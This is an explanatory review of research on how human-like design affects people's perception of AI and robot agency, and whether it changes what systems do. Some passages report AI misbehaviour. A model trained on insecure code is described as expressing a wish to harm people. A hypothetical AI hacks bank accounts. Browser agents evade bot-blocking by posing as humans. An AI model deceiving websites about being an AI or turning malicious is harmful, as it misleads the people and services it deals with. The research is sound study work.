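- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. A driver whose car sometimes refuses to start may say that it has moods, because this seems to make sense of its behaviour.
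- Sociality motivation is the wish for company. A lonely person has more reason to find a companion in a gadget.

Designers can give a robot eyes and a voice, but effectance and sociality motivation depend on the observer and the situation. Two people could therefore disagree about how much of a mind the same robot has, and one person's view could change after a month of loneliness. Under the theory, cues other than looks, such as a clever answer, could also prompt anthropomorphism. Because the theory explains anthropomorphism in general, it doesn't settle whether a given feature makes people see more agency, more experience or both.

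### The robot with and without its face

Gray and Wegner tested this with videos of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. They recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each of them a 12-second video of Kaspar moving. One version showed the robot from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible, and the other showed its human-like face. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the robot could plan actions and exercise self-control (agency), whether it could feel pain and fear (experience), and how uneasy it made them.

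| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Seen from behind | Face visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Experience | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| Unease | 1.32 | 1.77 |

People who saw Kaspar's face attributed more experience to it, such as the ability to suffer, but not more agency, such as the ability to plan. If anything, they attributed slightly less agency, though a difference that small could easily be chance. This counts against OpenAI's footnote as far as faces are concerned.

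The result has some weaknesses. Roughly 110 people answered these questions, so a large effect on agency is unlikely, but the data are still compatible with a rise of up to about a quarter of a point. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching. Kaspar did nothing in the film that called for planning, so people had little basis for judging its agency, and a face might affect their judgments more when a robot is visibly doing a job. Kaspar also looks like a child, and a child's face may suggest feelings more than forethought, so an adult face could have produced a different result.

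Other research supports this, though in less detail. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that people ascribed more emotional capacities, but not more cognitive ones, to robots in social roles than to robots in economic roles. *Seeing Minds in Others*, a thesis, used images ranging from mechanical robots through humanoid robots to agents with human features. People saw no more mind in a humanoid robot than in a mechanical one, and their ratings rose only when the images included actual human features. A humanoid body may therefore do very little to make people see more mind in a robot unless it also starts to look like a real person.

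Faces also seem to matter less than competence when people can observe both. In an experiment by Koda and Maes with a poker-playing agent, people's judgments of the agent's intelligence depended more on how well it played than on what its face looked like (mentioned in Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*).

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined the results of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, most consistently for social robots. But this average mixes many kinds of outcome, including how people felt about the robots and how they behaved towards them. It therefore can't show whether people saw more agency, only that human-like design often changes their reactions.

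### Iris, the self-driving car

A name and a voice had a clearer effect than Kaspar's face. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) describes an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, and some had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, had a female identity and spoke with a recorded human voice.

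After about six minutes of driving, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 on how smart it was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Waytz and colleagues averaged the four ratings, which came to 2.6 for the normal car, 5.9 for the unnamed self-driving car and 7.3 for Iris.

Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Self-driving had an effect of 1.44, so the average person with the unnamed self-driving car gave a higher rating than about 93% of the people with the normal car. The name, gender and voice added a further 0.65, so the average person with Iris gave a higher rating than about 74% of the people with the unnamed car.

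So the car's behavior mattered more than twice as much as its presentation. The larger effect also mostly reflects accurate perception, since a car that steers itself can do more without help than one that can't. The name and voice didn't improve the car's driving, so the extra 1.4 points reflect a change in how people saw the car.

Waytz and colleagues used a single combined score, so they couldn't separate agency from experience as Gray and Wegner did. Their questions are mostly about agency, which includes being smart, anticipating and planning, though feeling what is happening nearby could count as either. The question about feeling could explain the whole difference between Iris and the unnamed car only if its average rose by almost 6 points on a 10-point scale, so ratings of smartness, anticipation or planning almost certainly rose as well.

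It is less certain that the human-like features caused this. For the group with the unnamed car, an experimenter read out a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. For the Iris group, the car's own voice delivered almost the same script. Participants in that group therefore heard the car predict events on the road before they were asked how well it could anticipate them. This made Iris appear to know more, although the driving was the same in both groups. A car with a flat electronic voice and no name might have impressed participants just as much.

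### Talking like a person in text

Most people now meet AI as text on a screen, so any human-like manner has to come from the words. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist with simple scripted replies, and users credited it with understanding and empathy. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a more durable impression isn't necessarily more accurate.

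*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in chatbot replies. The study examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive and further replies to 100 prompts designed to bring out human-like answers. Three of the 17 kinds present the chatbot as an agent, by showing decisions, intentions or claims about what it may do. Another three, which involve reasoning, references to its own thinking and moral judgement, would also count as agency on Gray and colleagues' list. Most of the others express warmth, politeness, identity or a relationship with the user.

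A human-like manner may therefore suggest friendliness and feeling more often than agency, though Karami and colleagues didn't ask users what they perceived and tested models only up to GPT-4o. Manner can also be hard to separate from behaviour in text. One of their examples of apparent decision-making is a reply that begins "I made several changes to". If a coding agent writes this after editing a file, it is just reporting what it did, and the edited file is better evidence of agency than the human-like "I".

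A 2025 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did connect such language to what users perceive. The researchers had simulated users talk with several leading models and looked for 14 human-like behaviours. Most of these first appeared only after several exchanges, so tests of a single reply would miss them. An experiment with 1,101 people confirmed that the behaviours predict how human-like users find a chatbot. But a user might find a sympathetic chatbot very human-like without thinking it is good at planning or trusting it to book a train.

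### A translator with no personality

If human-like design were necessary for perceived agency, people would see very little agency in a plain tool. Mao and colleagues tested a translation website called TransLingo, which had no face, voice or persona and held no conversation. It appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back again, and 306 participants compared the result with the original. They then answered four questions, adapted from the Iris experiment, about how smart the system seemed and how well it could understand context, anticipate what would be written next, and plan and choose the best translation.

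Average scores in the four groups ranged from 5.7 to 6.8 out of 10, about the same as for the unnamed self-driving car, although the wording and the participants were different. TransLingo wasn't translating, so people were crediting it with planning based on a page of text prepared in advance. ChatGPT-4 had paraphrased the English texts, and for some groups a researcher had then revised the paraphrases to bring them closer to the originals.

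Participants who thought TransLingo more intelligent also tended to see more agency in it. The standardised coefficient was 0.65, so someone who rated its intelligence one standard deviation above average would typically rate its agency about two thirds of a standard deviation above average. Part of this link is unsurprising because the intelligence scale asked whether the system could understand the text accurately, and the agency scale asked how well it could understand context. Everyone answered both scales in one sitting, so the result can't show that judging the system intelligent made people see it as an agent.

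The comparison between versions of the output is more informative. With simple stories, the more faithful version raised perceived agency from 5.8 to 6.8, an effect size of about 0.52. With difficult passages from the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the more faithful version scored slightly lower on average, but the difference was not reliable. Participants could probably tell when a simple story had lost some content but not when a dense philosophical passage had. If so, output affects perceived agency only as far as people can judge it. However, Mao and colleagues collected the data on the two versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, so growing familiarity with AI could explain some of the differences.

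### When people learn that an AI is autonomous or can feel

Experimenters can remove every cue from looks, speech and movement by describing a system in writing. Pauketat and colleagues did this with an imaginary assistant called Corion in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time, act independently and change its own goals. Others read that it had moods and sensations, such as intense pleasure from a cool breeze in one story.

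Each of the first two experiments compared a description of Corion that affirmed one property with a description that denied it. Reading that Corion was autonomous raised its perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, which mainly shows that participants had paid attention. It also raised perceived sentience, the ability to sense and feel, by about 30 points. Reading that Corion was sentient raised perceived autonomy by about 37 points, even though that description didn't say whether Corion could act independently.

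In the other two experiments, participants read about both properties, and each property had a much smaller effect on judgements of the other. Sentience raised perceived autonomy by about 0.4 standard deviations, down from 1.64, and autonomy raised perceived sentience by about 0.25, down from 1.30 (calculated from the published statistics). People seem to use one property to guess at the other when they have no direct information about it.

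The guess may also follow partly from how people define sentience. Participants in a pilot study included free will among the capacities that make up sentience, so by their definition a sentient machine would be somewhat autonomous.

Like participants in the first two experiments, users of real products usually aren't told how independently the system can work. An emotional manner, such as a chatbot expressing delight, could therefore raise perceived agency by making the system seem able to feel. This is speculative because nobody in these experiments talked to Corion.

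It also conflicts with another of Gray and Wegner's experiments. They described a supercomputer to 45 people as either ordinary but powerful, able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions, or able to plan and act independently. The version with feelings scored 4.53 out of 5 for experience, against 1.03 for the ordinary version, but both scored 1.83 for agency. With about 15 people reading each description, Gray and Wegner might have missed a rise of half a point, but they would not have missed an effect as large as the one in Pauketat and colleagues' second experiment.

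Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. Gray and Wegner compared the feeling computer with a normal one. Pauketat and colleagues compared the sentient Corion with one that was "unable to perceive the world around them", and it is hard to see how an assistant that perceives nothing could control itself or make decisions. Some of the 37 points may therefore come from the comparison description making Corion seem less autonomous.

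The Corion experiments also used "autonomy" to mean something different from agenticness. The autonomous Corion decided on its own to stop its calculations and read about wind and heat. This is self-motivation, which OpenAI's definition of agenticness leaves out, and an owner who needed the calculations might think Corion had become a worse agent.

### Who gets the blame

Judgements about responsibility are a less direct measure of perceived agency. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after dealing with a user. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The AI had no face, voice or name, and the versions of the story differed in who made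 the decisions.

| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People held the AI more responsible, and the user less, when the AI chose how to get the money. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In this respect, their judgements resemble OpenAI's definition of agenticness, which is based on how independently a system pursues a goal, regardless of where the goal came from.

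However, the story in which the AI chooses the means also changes who did something wrong. The user who orders a hacking is a criminal, while the user who asks for money makes an innocent request. In an earlier study that used the innocent request, 20% of people mentioned autonomy when explaining their answers, but 18% mentioned broken rules and 26% mentioned intent or foreseeable consequences. A story in which the AI chose a harmless method would help separate agency from wrongdoing.

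Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who carried out an order to hack scored about 84 as a cause, compared with 62 for an AI that did the same. When the hacker chose the method, the human scored about 93 and the AI 80. People appear to think a human is freer to refuse. These stories didn't test whether people also hold an AI more responsible when it looks or sounds human, though the higher scores for humans suggest they might.

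Another version split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and directed each step, and an "agentic tool", which took the money. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78 versus 69), even though the model had done the planning. They may have given more weight to the part that acted, or the word "agentic" may have influenced them.

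The Iris experiment tested the effect of human-like design on blame. On a later drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's vehicle in an almost unavoidable crash. People blamed the self-driving cars more than the normal car, as we would expect if they saw the self-driving cars as agents. But they blamed Iris less than the unnamed self-driving car, by 0.44 standard deviations. Carro and Lagnado cite the opposite result from Joo (2024), who found that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives.

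Who was at fault may explain the difference. Waytz and colleagues reason that when a driver seems competent, people are readier to conclude that the other driver caused an accident, and in this study the other driver did. A car that seemed thoughtful might get more blame than a mindless one if it caused the crash. The researchers couldn't test this because every participant had the same accident. Since the same increase in perceived agency could raise or lower blame, measuring blame is a poor substitute for asking people directly about agency.

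### How much each cue changes

The table gives the main effects in standard deviations so that they can be compared. The figures for Kaspar and the supercomputer are calculated from published averages.

| What changed | Judgement | Effect | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car can drive itself | Mostly agency | 1.44 | Waytz and colleagues |
| Self-driving car has a name, gender and voice | Mostly agency | 0.65 | Waytz and colleagues |
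| Robot's face is visible | Agency | −0.14, could be chance | Gray and Wegner |
| Robot's face is visible | Experience | 0.52 | Gray and Wegner |
| Simple text comes back more faithful | Agency | 0.52 | Mao and colleagues |
| Difficult text comes back more faithful | Agency | −0.25, could be chance | Mao and colleagues |
| Computer described as planning and acting alone | Agency | 2.6 | Gray and Wegner |
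| Assistant described as autonomous | Autonomy | 3.2 | Pauketat and colleagues |

The descriptions have by far the largest effects because they gave participants the answer. Among the cues that people had to interpret, goal-directed behaviour influenced perceived agency the most. The experiments used different questions and scales, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The contrast between Iris's voice and Kaspar's face is harder to dismiss. One explanation is that a voice raises perceived agency mainly through what it says, since sensible, well-timed speech gives people a reason to think that a machine understands its situation and a face does not. But Iris, unlike Kaspar, had a job to do, and its rating combined agency with a question about feeling. The two experiments might have agreed more closely if they had used the same machine and the same questions.

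The claim in OpenAI's footnote is therefore plausible for systems that speak, but the evidence is weak for systems that only look human. The footnote also doesn't mention behaviour, which has a stronger effect and can make people see agency in a plain website or a moving triangle.

Most of the participants were English speakers in the United States or Britain, and the pattern may differ elsewhere. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues on the belief that objects can have spirits. Among East Asian participants, this belief was associated with ascribing more thought to robots but no more emotion, while among Western participants it was associated with ascribing more emotion but no more thought. A face that leads Americans to attribute feelings to a robot might therefore lead people in another culture to attribute plans to it.

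None of these experiments had people watch a capable AI agent do the same long job with and without a human-like persona, then rate its planning and its feelings separately. The Iris experiment came closest, but Iris only had to follow a road for a few minutes. People who have watched an agent repair a program for an hour have much better evidence of what it can do, so a friendly voice might add very little to their impression of it.

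## Can human-like design change what a system actually does?

Putting a smiling face on a robot vacuum doesn't change its motors, sensors or software, so its cleaning ability and capacity for autonomy stay the same. Likewise, a coding agent gains no ability when its maker gives it a first name and a cartoon portrait. In cases like these, human-like design changes only what people perceive.

Human-like design might change what a system does in three ways. People may trust a human-like system and supervise it less, which would grant it more autonomy. In a language model, whatever produces a human-like manner may also change how the model works. And a human-like body has hands and legs, which have practical uses besides making it look familiar.

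### Do people hand more over to a human-like system?

Human-like design can increase a system's autonomy through trust only if it makes people trust the system more and that trust leads them to hand over more work.

There is good evidence that people delegate more to systems they trust. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants in grammar, travel and image tasks could make decisions themselves or leave them to an AI. They were much more likely to delegate if they believed more strongly that the AI would be right, or if they generally trusted automation more. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people's delegation preferences correlated more strongly with trust than with motivation, difficulty or risk.

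It is less clear that human-like design raises trust. In the largest test, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability separately. The more human-like presentation had a name (Alex in English), a human emoji as its picture, an informal style and uneven response times. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

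People rated the chatbot about 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale when it had both sets of features than when it had neither, but they didn't rate it significantly more competent or intelligent. Participants then played a trust game with real incentives, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The average amounts for the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. A rough calculation from the published figures is consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is very small.

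The two studies are compatible. If people delegate to an AI because they expect it to be right, a friendlier manner shouldn't lead them to delegate more if it doesn't change that expectation. A voice that makes a system seem more competent, as Iris's may have done in the driving simulator, could increase delegation.

Results also varied by country. The human-like versions raised self-reported trust in Brazil, and one of them lowered it in Japan. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these results exploratory. They compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Each country also had only about 100 people per version.

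Entrusting points to a chatbot after a talk about cooking is also very different from letting an agent send emails. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly notes that in most earlier research on trust, a human made the final decision and the AI only helped. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) adds that much research on delegation relies on surveys and hypothetical scenarios, which record what people say they would do. The evidence on whether human-like design leads people to grant a system more autonomy is therefore thin, and the best experiment found no effect on a related measure.

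How much freedom users give an agent may depend mostly on the task, which would leave little room for human-like design to change it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide autonomy for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm any irreversible action that other people would see. They seemed to decide how far to trust it separately for each task. However, they all used the same agent, so the study couldn't show whether they would have given a more human-like one more freedom.

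A friendly manner also can't raise approval rates much when they are already very high. Claude Code's users, for example, already approved nearly all the requests they saw. In such a product, human-like design would matter more if it led people to turn off the requests or connect the agent to their bank account.

### A persona can change how a model works

A language model's manner comes from the same network that chooses its actions, whereas a face painted on a robot has no connection to the robot's software. A developer can give a model a persona by describing a character in its instructions or by training it to behave like one, and either method could affect the model's work as well as its tone.

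In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain in three steps how this might happen.

1. In its first stage of training, a model learns to simulate many personas, as Andreas and Janus had argued.
2. Later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant.
3. Each training example is also evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant secretly writes unsafe code, the model may infer that it is malicious, and so simulate a character who is malicious in other ways too.

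The third step would explain why a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing the same code no longer suggested bad character.

Researchers have also found patterns in models' internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and others showed in 2025 that strengthening one of these patterns brings out the corresponding behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such patterns in the model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its first stage of training, and these early patterns could still steer the finished assistant. In *Story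 Imprinting* (2026), assistants took on traits of human characters after training on third-person stories about those characters, although the stories gave no direct information about the assistant.

These traits affect work as well as conversation. A coding agent that makes things up needs more supervision, which lowers its independent execution. Marks and colleagues also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and tended to reason and decide worse when it did. However, trouble in the game could have caused both the panic and the bad decisions.

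Developers can't necessarily avoid the problem by removing human-like behaviour. Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to appear emotionless might lead the model to infer that the character has feelings and is hiding them. The assistant could then seem emotionless but be more prone to deceive.

How much the persona explains is an open question. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant persona is the source of all the goal-directed behaviour in an AI assistant, or whether the underlying model might have aims of its own. They also caution that researchers may find patterns left over from early training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

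If they are broadly right, a model picks up both its human-like manner and its agency partly by learning to predict people. The two could then be correlated across language models even if neither caused the other. Developers also deliberately make models more human-like in manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly.

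### Personas in tests of agents

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested whether a persona irrelevant to the task affects an agent's work. Before each task, they added a short exchange in which the user told the model that it was, for example, a woman, a Buddhist or a farmer, and the model agreed to help. They tried 23 personas with three models on five benchmarks.

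The largest changes were in a card game that requires planning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2% with no persona, 77.0% with the persona of a white person and 45.0% with that of a person from Africa. On tasks that involved operating a computer or querying a database, scores typically changed by two to five points. Some scores improved, such as DeepSeek-V3's completion rate on simulated household tasks, which rose from 86% to 92% with the persona of an Asian person.

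The comparison with "no persona" is flawed because Cao and colleagues left out the whole opening exchange in that condition. Any extra conversation might have lowered the scores, and in the card game, 17 of the 18 scores listed for racial and geographic personas were below the no-persona score. But this can't explain the 32-point gap between the white and African personas, since both had the same kind of exchange. Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The household scores are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a two-point difference would be a single task. The models tested are also much less capable than those of October 2026.

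Personas that suit the task do less harm. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that telling a model it was an expert usually helped or made no significant difference, while irrelevant persona details could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Their methods for reducing this sensitivity worked only for the largest and most capable models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a finding that expert personas can improve performance on some kinds of task but make a model worse at retrieving knowledge.

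Personas may also have less influence than other parts of the prompt. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that held up across different stories came from descriptions that referred to actions. Telling an agent that it "checks everything twice" might therefore change its work more reliably than calling it Emma. The paper also cites studies in which the traits models reported on questionnaires often didn't match their behaviour. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) adds that models often fail to keep up a persona when someone rephrases the prompt or the conversation is long.

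A human-like manner can therefore affect what a language model can do. But it can help or hurt depending on the model and the task, so a more human-like persona doesn't generally make a model more agentic.

### Hands, legs and hidden operators

Stairs, door handles, kettles and screwdrivers all suit the human body. A robot with two legs and five-fingered hands could in principle use them without modification, so it could succeed in more environments. This is the clearest way human-like design can add ability, and it would raise the robot's agenticness under OpenAI's definition.

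The benefit of a human-like body comes from what it can do, not from its resemblance to a person. A robot with two arms on a wheeled column can open a fridge, and a four-legged robot can climb stairs, though neither would pass for human. Removing a humanoid's face would not make it worse at carrying laundry. Two legs can even reduce a robot's independence, because it has to keep its balance.

A human-like body makes a robot look most like an independent agent, but it also makes the robot easy for a person to operate, because the operator's arm and hand movements translate naturally into the robot's.

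In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg later reported that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots could walk on their own. A guest who watched one pour a drink and hold a conversation could easily have credited the robot with the abilities of the person controlling it.

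The company 1X was more open about its humanoid, NEO, when it began taking orders in October 2025. It told customers they could schedule one of its staff to guide the robot through chores it didn't know. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and reported that a human operator controlled everything she saw it do. As with any remote-controlled robot, the agency came from the operator. But 1X planned to use such sessions as training data, so remote control could help later versions work without an operator.

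Researchers sometimes hide the person operating a robot. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Pepper appeared to run the study itself. Pepper welcomed participants to "my study" and promised to reward them for their performance, while a person operated it out of sight.

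### Moltbook

With text, it can be even harder to tell who is acting. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents soon debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems had begun to act for themselves. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

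*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that AI agents wrote the posts on Moltbook on their own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found a security hole that let people post as any agent they liked. The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 early posts and concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether a human or an AI had written them.

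Li tried to separate the two by timing. Agents on the site usually ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

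| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a human | 54.8% |

Li also traced six of the themes that had attracted attention, such as the religion, to the first accounts to post about them. None of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on the method, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, as we would expect if their owners were more closely involved. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% at the peak before the shutdown to 47.9% in the burst of activity after it. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods or sets of accounts, and the change in the autonomous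 share shows how much the estimate depends on the time of measurement.

Irregular timing also doesn't prove that a person chose the words, because an owner might start an agent at odd hours and leave the wording to it. Regular timing doesn't show much agenticness either, since a script that posts the same advertisement every four hours would get a perfect score for autonomy. The figures describe accounts with at least five posts, so they don't measure the share of posts that people directed.

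Other researchers agree that the evidence is mixed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts in 15 days from the most active account, about one every three and a half minutes, which points to automation. But the study didn't check that the accounts were non-human. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the agents "are not fully autonomous" because their owners write files that set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules. By that standard few commercial agents would be autonomous either, since nearly all work from instructions people wrote. OpenAI's definition allows for such instructions.

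Moltbook's agents sounded most independent when they talked about consciousness and rebellion, but such talk is weak evidence of how independent they were. An agent that repaired a program overnight would have been much better evidence of agenticness, though it would have attracted less attention.

### Agents that pass for people

An agent can also seem human because nobody discloses that it is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default, either to users or to outsiders such as websites, for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. Since the index relies on public documents, some of the 21 may disclose it in practice. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy the agents.

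Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites much as a Chrome browser would and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's. The maker of Browser Use advertises that the agent can browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots. By contrast, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so websites can confirm where they came from.

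This kind of human likeness can directly affect what an agent does. If a shop's website blocks known bots but admits an agent that looks like a human customer, the agent can complete a purchase it otherwise couldn't, even though its model and tools haven't improved and the shop hasn't knowingly given permission. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. So the best evidence that seeming human increases a system's freedom to act may come from websites that mistake agents for people, rather than from users who find them likeable.

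### Levels of deception

Babel and colleagues propose four levels for classifying how far a system misleads people about being human, based on what the system claims about itself.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human-like | A silent delivery robot |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is "just a robot" |
| 2 | Human likeness and agency, with no correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
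| 3 | Selfhood as well, such as feelings or a lasting identity | Replika, a companion chatbot that tells users it misses them |

They recommend level 1 for most uses. They would allow level 2 only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. They want users to give informed consent at every level. They also note that level 3 may already conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative techniques and requires disclosure when people interact with an AI.

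In Babel and colleagues' example, a robot vacuum changes level while cleaning equally well, which shows how little these levels depend on ability. A silent vacuum is at level 0. If its maker programs it to say "I love to vacuum!", it moves to level 3, because it speaks, calls itself "I" and claims to love something. If it adds that it is only a robot and can't really love things, it drops to level 1.

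The framework is less suited to systems that act on their own. Babel and colleagues treat claims of agency as potentially deceptive because they think machines can't have the mental states that such claims suggest. But when a coding agent reports that it changed three files, the claim may be accurate. A better rule for such systems would compare the claim with what the system did. Babel and colleagues also rate the remotely operated Pepper at level 2 because of its script, although hiding the human operator was the more important deception. The framework is a workshop draft, and they call for empirical work on which uses people find acceptable.

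### An experiment that would separate perception from fact

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two kinds of human likeness at once. A similar experiment could replace one of them with real differences in autonomy.

Suppose participants supervise one of four versions of an agent while it reorganises a small company's files and answers its email. Two versions can finish most of the work alone, and two often get stuck because the researchers have removed their memory and their ability to check results. In each pair, one version writes plain status messages and the other has a name, a portrait and a warm manner. A separate program adds this persona after the agent has chosen its actions. The agent never receives the persona as input, so it can't affect the agent's work.

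The researchers would first run both kinds of agent without users to measure what each can do alone. Participants would then decide which actions need their approval. In every session, the agent would propose one harmful action, such as deleting the wrong folder, to test whether participants read the requests they approve. Afterwards, participants would rate how well the agent could plan and, separately, how much it could feel.

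Two more groups would use agents whose own instructions include the persona, to test the effect of manner. The possible effects of human-like design would then show up in different measurements.

| Measurement | If design changes only perception | If it also raises trust | If the persona also changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ability to plan or feel | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Actions allowed without approval | No change | Rises | May change |
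| Harmful actions approved | No change | Rises | May change |
| Jobs finished with no user present | No change | No change | Rises or falls |

The experiment would also show whether a persona is riskier on a weak agent than on a strong one. People may quickly notice that an agent is incompetent, however charming it is, or they may overlook mistakes they would have caught in an agent without a persona. Detecting an average persona effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people across the four main groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the persona's effects on weak and strong agents would take about 3,200.

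Testing the effect of body shape would require robots. One experiment would compare the same humanoid with and without a face, running the same software, to change its appearance without changing its abilities. Another would change a robot's abilities but not its appearance by fitting it with either human-like hands or simple grippers, covered so that they looked alike.
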